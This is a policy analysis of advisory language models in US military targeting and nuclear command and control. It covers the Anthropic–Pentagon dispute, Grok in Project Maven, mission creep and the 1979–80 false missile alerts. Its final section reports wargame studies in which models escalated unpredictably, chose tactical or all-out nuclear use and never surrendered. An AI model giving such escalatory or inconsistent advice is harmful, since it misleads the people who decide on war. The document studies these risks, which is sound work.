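On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department. Kane and Chaudhry report that it created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. It also called for the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release and left the method to later guidance. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. On 1 May it had expanded the number of suppliers with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and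 Chaudhry argue that it has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match.

Thirty days allow some testing but not much. At 30 sets of intercepts a day, testers could check about 630 in the 21 or so working days. If the model made no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that it errs in fewer than about one summary in 210. If the staff builds and keeps test sets, it could rerun them on the next model much faster, so the 30-day rule would be a bigger obstacle for the first model in a given use than for its successors.

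### Contracts for "any lawful use"

Hegseth's January memo also instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Before that, a supplier's usage policy was one of the few documents that listed a model's intended and excluded uses. Anthropic's policy, for instance, ruled out applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

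The provision allowing any lawful use conflicts somewhat with the Pentagon's own ethical principles, which call for testing within well-defined uses, because nobody could test a model for every lawful use. The provision limits what a supplier may forbid, but a command can still approve a model for writing meeting minutes and nothing else. Without the supplier's list of forbidden uses, however, the command needs its own list of approved uses to notice when the model's use changes, and it is unclear whether any current rule requires a headquarters to keep one for classified work.

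### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The reliability point resembles a safety assurance finding because it concerns whether a particular model is fit for a particular purpose.

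Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. Officials objected to a supplier having a say. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

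Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department gave itself six months to phase out Claude. The war in Iran began on 28 February, and American forces kept using Claude in it.

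Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. It won almost every claim in California, where the court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and that the measures were "illegal and baseless", although the department remained free to choose its supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

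In an April order, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, attributed the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract, but declined to suspend the designation at that stage. In September a panel upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

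On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

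The California judge found that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual and that the company could not enforce them technically. The majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a usage policy is only a promise by the customer, while training shapes which requests a model declines. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

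Anthropic and the Pentagon did not dispute most advisory uses. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Human officers could use Claude's work to choose targets as long as they made the decisions. An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his explanation that Anthropic's exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

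The dispute therefore never covered summaries of intercepts that lead to a strike, and the public argument did not address how reliable Claude had to be in the intelligence work it was already doing.

A supplier would also be a poor guard against mission creep. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it would usually learn of a new use from the news or a contractor. Michael said in a declaration that the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, an officer with four minutes to decide would have had to use that time to call the company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. That risk is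 a reason for the military to check for mission creep itself.

### What other suppliers allow

Several of Anthropic's competitors once had broader bans. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications until January 2024. From 2018 until February 2025, Google's AI principles excluded weapons, and they now refer to human oversight and international law instead. Meta's terms had barred military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 the company opened them to American defence agencies and their contractors.

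The AI companies' public commitments leave a lot of room for targeting work. A ranked list of targets that an officer must approve seems to breach none of OpenAI's three red lines, because the officer's approval means the decision is not automated. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the California court quotes from a press report. He was writing about a rival just after the Pentagon announced it would cut ties with his own company, so his judgement calls for some caution.

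In March 2026 Google announced AI agents for unclassified military work, according to CBS News. The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that more than 600 Google employees have since demanded that the company not supply AI for classified operations. Employees may be able to change what a company sells, but they are no better able than the company to see what an analyst pastes into a chat window.

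### What the Pentagon swore about Grok

An official claim about a language model and the Iran campaign emerged from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI, with a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

*Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes Stanley as writing that "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows" enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He said this showed the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok's government version had made possible. According to The Straits Times, he also said Grok was in use within Project Maven.

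The sentence is about Maven's workflows, which combine several programs. Fields (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, an article for The Hill, presents it as a statement about the chatbot, which makes Grok's part sound much larger. In the passages that reporters quoted, Stanley did not claim that Grok had chosen any target, and he did not separate Grok's contribution from Claude's. Maven had used Claude first, and the military was still using it in March. Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, concludes that the public record does not establish that Grok selected targets, authorised strikes or fired weapons.

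Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance because the government wanted to keep the turbines running. He compared large data centres to munitions factories. His declaration is good evidence that Grok was part of the targeting platform, but weak evidence of what it did there.

The declaration also shows that one model can cover a wide range of work. Stanley listed military planning, report writing, logistics forecasting, analysis of enemy positions, personnel management and medical supply lines. However, Grok was in Maven by June and joined GenAI.mil only at the end of August, so it did not follow the path from office to operations.

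### Documented and feared creep

Most documented moves of language models from office to operational use were planned. Officials chose to put language models into Maven, and Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security users. No public case shows text from an office chatbot ending up unnoticed in a strike file. This is limited reassurance, because pasted text has no label showing where it came from.

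In the best-documented example of something like creep, Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag outdated entries, such as the one for the school in Minab. They in effect expected the platform to perform a safety function that it did not yet have.

The evidence of dependence is stronger. The government called Anthropic a security risk but still gave itself six months, during a war, to replace Claude. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that his command had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports. He recalled that the military's ability to gather and analyse data had limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan around 2010. A command that plans for a thousand targets a day can't simply return to the old methods when someone doubts the software. But Mark Montgomery,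 the retired admiral, told CBS News that the war could be fought without AI, although that would be "less desirable".

Some changes to office work could affect operations even if the tool's use never gradually expands. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the pilot succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Until now, only designated officials could make those decisions. The Air Force had described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

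Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such errors but might also misclassify information faster. If the system classifies a report too highly, the report may never reach the staff who need it or the model that summarises for them. Still, Feinberg's order differs from creep in that a named official made the decision and the department will start small before deciding whether to expand.

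### The case for reuse

Defenders of wide access reply that general-purpose tools are meant to be used for new tasks. Staff who use spreadsheets for payroll don't ask permission to use one for fuel. If they needed approval for each new task, they would go back to doing the work by hand or turn to unapproved tools. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon's testing, also call the removal of older barriers to adoption long overdue. Users also remain bound by law and doctrine. An officer who approves a strike based on a bad paragraph has the same duties whether the program that wrote it began as an office assistant or a targeting tool.

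The reply is convincing about responsibility and about prompts, since a rule that treated every new question as a new use would be unworkable. But the comparison with a spreadsheet is misleading. A spreadsheet adds up fuel as accurately as salaries, while a language model's reliability, as Kane and Chaudhry stress, varies enormously between tasks. An officer can therefore infer little from months of good meeting minutes about how well the model handles translated calls. He still has a legal duty to verify the target, but he can't learn from a data protection test how much checking a summary needs.

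### Triggers for reassessment

A workable rule would exempt most new prompts and require evaluation when a change affects the chance of an error or the harm it can do. The Pentagon already evaluates new models. It should also evaluate four other kinds of change, most of which a headquarters could detect from records it keeps or could easily start keeping.

| Change | Where it would show | What to check again |
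|---|---|---|
| New data source | A request for access, or a new connection to a database | Error rate on that material, such as merged identities in translated calls |
| New user group | Accounts from another unit or specialism | Whether these users catch planted errors |
| New downstream consumer | Another staff, database or program starts to receive the output | The worst harm an error could now do, and the safeguards around it |
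| Shorter decision time | The interval between the output and the decision based on it | Whether a proper check still fits |

Data sources are the easiest to monitor because somebody has to grant access to them. The security officer's form could include a question about which decisions the answers will inform. Downstream consumers are the hardest to monitor because staff can copy text by hand. If the tool marked each passage with its origin and approved use, and target databases required a source for each claim, the analyst who pasted the sentence would at least have to delete the mark or report the sentence's origin.

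Decision time needs a threshold for review, measured against the last assessed use rather than last month's practice. Suppose the original assessment assumed two hours between summary and decision, and a cut of more than half triggers a review. If a staff shortened the interval by 40 percent five times, it would end at about nine minutes. No single cut would exceed half, but the second would leave the interval 64 percent below the original two hours and trigger a review.

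The work would be manageable. If each of a headquarters' 200 uses triggered one review a year, reviewers would handle about four a week. Most would take about an hour because the change would be minor, such as a new user group for the travel-form assistant. A few would need a trial with planted errors. During a review, staff could keep using the tool under the terms of its last assessment.

Someone also has to be responsible for the reviews. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to assurance. The Pentagon's September instruction on software, which includes checks on each AI capability in its particular use, may offer a better basis. It would be stronger if it listed the changes that require a component to repeat those checks.

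In the invented case, the first review would have been due when the analyst started working on the translated calls, before the targeting staff had seen any summaries. Testers could have found the fault then by adding two men with the same surname to old intercepts. At that stage, an error would only have wasted some of the headquarters' reading time.

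## Advisory language models in nuclear command and control

Early testing of a summariser matters even more for nuclear forces, where officers may have minutes to judge a warning and nobody can call back a missile after launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. There is no public evidence that a language model has advised anyone on a nuclear launch, but American commanders want AI for decision support in this field. In 1979 and 1980 their warning system reported Soviet attacks that did not exist, first because of misplaced simulated data and then because of a faulty chip, neither of which controlled a weapon.

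### The parts of NC3 and where advice enters

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how missile warning worked at the time. The equipment and some of the commands have changed since, but the sequence of steps is probably still a good guide.

Warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor. Ground radars then track the missile. The two sensors rely on different physical effects, so whatever causes a false reading in a satellite is unlikely to cause one in a radar. Computers turn the signals into missile counts, which they send to command posts. In 1980 there were four posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate site.

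Officers at the posts then assessed the data together by conference. Duty officers handled the first kind, the missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a threat assessment conference. The president would have joined a missile attack conference, but nobody had convened one by October 1980. From January 1979 to June 1980 the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference.

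In planning, staffs continually prepare options that a president could choose from in a crisis. The table gives hypothetical examples of what a language model might contribute to each part.

| Part of NC3 | What people do | What a model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Watch satellite and radar data for launches | A note comparing an odd signal with earlier false alarms |
| Assessment | Judge whether the signals mean an attack | A summary of sensor data, intelligence reports and the other side's recent moves |
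| Conferencing | Brief senior officers and the president | Talking points, or answers to a leader's questions |
| Planning | Prepare and compare options | Draft options with the enemy's likely responses |

All four would count as decision support. Carrying the order to the crews leaves little room for advice.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted a similar document to a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has now made a similar commitment. Congress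 also stated, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Like the Pentagon's assurances about targeting, these statements concern the decision but set no requirements for the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch because a model's summary described a routine exercise as preparations for an attack would still have had full control of the decision. Saltini and Pan also point out that there is no simple way to verify the commitments.

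Leaders of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, have said they want AI in a supporting role. General Anthony Cotton, its previous commander, said AI could automate data collection and speed up processing and sharing with allies. He also called for research into "the risks of cascading effects of AI models" and into the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decisions. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said AI would not replace humans in key decisions. Correll expects it to flag signs of change long before an analyst could, and to give leaders decision-support tools and wargames. He warned in August 2026 that adversaries' AI could leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026).

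Adoption has been slower than these speeches might suggest. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mentioned work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity as an exception.

### The memo about Anthropic's models

A Pentagon memo of 6 March 2026 seems to place a language model closer to nuclear weapons. In it, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the key systems included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, and that a senior official confirmed the memo was authentic. *Pentagon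 opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that officials had to prioritize systems supporting such missions. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second, nearly identical memo, dated 2 April, that moved the deadline to 29 September and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The memo is weak evidence about launch decisions. A system that supports nuclear weapons could hold maintenance records or order spare parts. Davies may also have listed the most sensitive missions first without knowing whether any of them used Claude. CBS News later wrote only that the memo "hinted" at such uses.

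Davies's order also concerned the supplier, not the task. A command could comply by using another company's model instead of Claude for the same task, and the reported text did not require it to test either model's output. Commands seeking an exemption had to show that they had no alternative and submit a plan for reducing the risk.

During the same dispute, the Pentagon's technology chief asked about a hypothetical intercontinental missile attack on the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of the discussion. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* describes the question as whether the military could use Claude to shoot the missile down. The limit Anthropic wanted on weapons without human involvement included nuclear weapons, but it would have allowed a model to write a summary for the officers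 who assess a warning.

### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet missile attack because someone had mistakenly loaded simulated data into the live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD recognised and corrected the error in only three minutes. If both accounts are right, the alarm could reach the White House before the correction did.

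Hart and Goldwater explained what caused that alarm but not which check exposed it as false. The satellites and radars could not have confirmed the attack, because it existed only in NORAD's computers. NORAD (1980) treated the false display as seriously as an aircraft crash, assigning it to a review board that worked much like an accident investigation and took four months to complete its testing and analysis.

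The next failure came from a single chip, which cost 46 cents according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to show that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A faulty chip in the device that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The chip did not detect missiles, analyse data or control a weapon.

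The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defense secretary to the president, dates the first error to 28 May 1980. That error lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it at once. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Even so, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. SAC's display then showed intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon's showed launches from submarines. During the conference that followed, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

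Staff concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons:

1. The satellites and radars, some of which sent data directly to every post, had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. The command posts were receiving different numbers.

NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, and SAC's crews went back to their aircraft. Engineers had changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error, but the defense secretary told the president that the software did not identify it immediately.

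NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test message and installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending for the first time. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. GAO (1981) reported that changes since the 1979 alarm should also have kept test data out of the operational system. GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to the chip and to lax test procedures.

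Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because experienced people judged the data correctly. That is good evidence for human review, but staff at SAC and the Pentagon had a second source that did not pass through the faulty device. The senators also saw confusion at the command posts and asked whether the same staff could have recognised a real attack if false data had preceded it.

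A language model's error would be harder to spot than the chip's because two of the three signs that exposed the chip would probably be missing. The model would write a coherent account, so the sequence of events would make sense. If all the posts gave the same model the same reports, their summaries would probably agree. The third sign, direct sensor data, would still show whether missiles were in the air, but it would not help with a false claim about what the other side intended.

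The senators also found that the armed forces bought warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. Those rules classified equipment by type, much as an office tool keeps its approval when it moves into operations. Hart and Goldwater objected to the delays and wanted an exemption so that NORAD could buy better equipment sooner. GAO found no sign that the rules would hinder the planned upgrades.

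### What nuclear surety rules cover

Nuclear surety is the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Department of Defense Directive 3150.02 sets four standards for it. A weapon involved in an accident must not produce a nuclear yield. Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without an order from a competent authority. Measures must prevent inadvertent arming, launch or release. Weapons must have adequate security.

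A launch based on a false warning could satisfy all four standards. The president is a competent authority, the crews would act deliberately on a valid order, and the weapons would work as designed. The standards protect against a weapon that goes off without orders, but they don't cover whether the information that led to the order was true.

The Air Force applies the standards to software through its Manual 91-119, which broadly covers programs that help to authorise, arm, target or launch a nuclear weapon. The manual probably covers a planning program that loads target data into a missile, but probably not a program that drafts options for officers to discuss, as long as people transfer the chosen option into the system that prepares the weapon.

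Warning systems have a separate form of certification. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, written for his nomination to lead Strategic Command, notes that the command is responsible for the integrity of the warning and attack assessment system. US Space Command runs the sensors and the computers that fuse their data. Correll promised oversight that included "operational certification, system integration, comprehensive end-to-end testing". Software that counts missiles is therefore subject to strict testing although it only informs people. The chip that failed in 1980 was part of this kind of system, and the case for certifying a warning display does not depend on whether it controls a weapon.

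A language model at a headquarters might escape both regimes. Strategic Command's NC3 Enterprise Center sets requirements and engineering standards, and the armed services buy and run the equipment. If officials declared a summariser part of the warning system, it would need certification. If an intelligence staff used it beside that system and read its summary aloud in a conference, the public rules do not clearly require anyone to certify it. Under the military safety standard, a summariser with no independent safeguard behind it would need the same level of rigor as software that fires a weapon by itself.

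Correll also supported adding data from "non-traditional sensors" to improve warning. More sources would give officers a better chance of catching an error in any one of them. But officers would also have more to read in the same few minutes, and so more reason to ask a model for a summary.

### The minutes available

Some nuclear plans allow launch under attack, in which a president launches land-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. The other times in this timetable are invented for illustration.

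| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and computers report it | 2 | 28 |
| Radars confirm it and officers assess the threat | 8 | 20 |
| Staff convene a conference and reach the president | 4 | 16 |
| Officers brief the president on the attack and the options | 4 | 12 |
| The president decides | 4 | 8 |
| The order reaches the crews and the missiles leave | 8 | 0 |

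Missiles launched from submarines take less time to arrive. If they took 15 minutes and radar confirmation took only one, the steps other than briefing and deciding would use all 15 minutes, so staff would have to convene the conference earlier or skip a step. Hart and Goldwater warned that such missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving officers with fewer sources of information as the attack went on.

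The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted about 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Staff doubted the data early, but ending the alert took much longer because every post had to learn that there was no threat.

Suppose that in the four-minute briefing an officer reads out a model's summary: the enemy moved its mobile missiles out of their garrisons in the three weeks before the launches, which suggests the start of an all-out attack. The radars can confirm the launches, but not whether the movements were an annual exercise that the model mistook for preparations for war. Analysts could find out by reading the original reports, but probably not in four minutes. A second officer's agreement would add little, because everyone in the conference has heard the same summary and people tend to accept such output without enough checking.

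A president doesn't have to launch under attack. Submarines at sea would survive a strike on the land-based missiles, so the president could wait until the facts were clear. Waiting is the best safeguard against a false summary, but a summary that described the attack as all-out would make waiting seem more dangerous.

The same problem can arise before a launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that reassurances about a human in the loop overlook "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they fly. The article claims that the military is increasingly adding AI to systems that predict launches. It is a critic's account, based on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements, and its prediction that such tools will encourage preemptive strikes is speculative. But the article is right that the evidence is different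 before a launch. Officers may have days instead of minutes to assess signs of an attack, but no radar can detect a missile that is still on the ground, so they would have to rely on intelligence reports, which a language model would summarise.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models make decisions in a crisis. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models played invented nations in a wargame. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

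In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

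In 95 percent of the games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, without necessarily using a weapon. Tactical nuclear use was also common. Each model played 14 sides, and Claude used tactical weapons in 12, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

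GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical weapons in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. This could matter for advice given under attack, when everyone faces a deadline. The sample is small, and Payne warns that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

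Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models recommended actions from a fixed list on behalf of a real country. The team asked each question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

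Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but threats were more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

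The result most relevant to decision support is that the models were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's word choice partly random, and a military tool might use a less random one. But consistent advice can still be bad, as Gemini gave the most stable answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

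Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, while the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark almost never recommended nuclear use. Claude never chose it in the benchmark, but a slightly older version did in 12 of the 14 sides it played in Payne's games. Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns, whereas the benchmark's models answered one question at a time. The contrast suggests that the design of a test strongly affects the rate of nuclear use, and neither rate predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis.

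Neither study included people who could reject the models' advice, or gave experts the same tasks for comparison. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts and multiple-choice answers, and when they offered "None of the above" in a small check, models picked it for 19 percent of the escalation questions. The models they tested also lacked the documents, tools and instructions that a military system would have. More importantly, both studies asked the models to choose an action. In NC3, a model would more likely summarise reports or explain a signal, and even one with very restrained preferences could mistake an exercise for an attack.

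A test closer to that use would give officers a record like the one from 3 June 1980, with false missile counts on one display and no missiles on another. Half the officers would also receive a model's summary. Testers could measure how long each group took to identify the false alarm, then repeat the trial with a real attack hidden among the false data, the case that worried Hart and Goldwater.

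### Better warning, bans and a numerical limit

Supporters of advisory AI have a serious argument, because time is the main constraint in nuclear warning and a tool that saves time could prevent a mistake. If a model detected unusual troop movements a week before an analyst did, leaders could telephone the other side before anyone launched. In 1980, a program could have compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor feeds and flagged the mismatch within seconds. But that task needs only a simple program, which engineers could test far more thoroughly than a language model. The strongest case for a language model is in the slower work of intelligence and planning, where staff have time to check its output.

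Former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discussed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* whether better data and decision support reduce nuclear risk or just make escalation faster and harder to understand. The answer may depend on how leaders use the time they gain. Risk falls if they spend it checking, but if both sides plan around faster assessments, each may feel pressure to decide sooner.

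Saltini and Pan would hold these systems to a numerical limit, as regulators do for nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that countries could agree to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would work through each way an accident could start, including false threat data generated by a model, and estimate how often every safeguard would fail.

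A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. Suppose it happens three times a year, other systems miss one error in 1,000, operators miss one in 1,000 of the errors that get past those systems, and leaders act on one in 100 of those that reach them. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then 3 in 100 million, which is below the limit. If the operators instead read a model's summary of the same false data and miss one error in 10, the yearly chance rises to 3 in a million, 30 times the limit, even though a person still makes every decision.

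Nobody could measure most of these numbers well. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that countries may find they can't estimate the risk with confidence. They argue that even a failed attempt would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The numbers would be most useful for comparing two arrangements, such as the same warning post with and without a model's summary, because the uncertain figures common to both would cancel out.

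A ban would be simpler because it would not require estimating very small probabilities. It would also suit conferences during an attack, when a summary is hardest to check. However, Saltini and Pan doubt that excluding certain kinds of AI would guarantee a low enough risk, because a rule about one technology may not cover the next. Banning models from the screens in a command post would also not stop an analyst elsewhere from using one to write a report that officers later read there.

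A narrower rule could cover both cases. Commands could keep a model's text out of warning displays and attack conferences unless officers would have time to check each claim against a source the model did not process. Intelligence reports that rely on a model could carry a label disclosing this all the way to the command post. Planners could use models more freely to draft options in peacetime, as long as other staff checked each option before it went into the plans a president would see.
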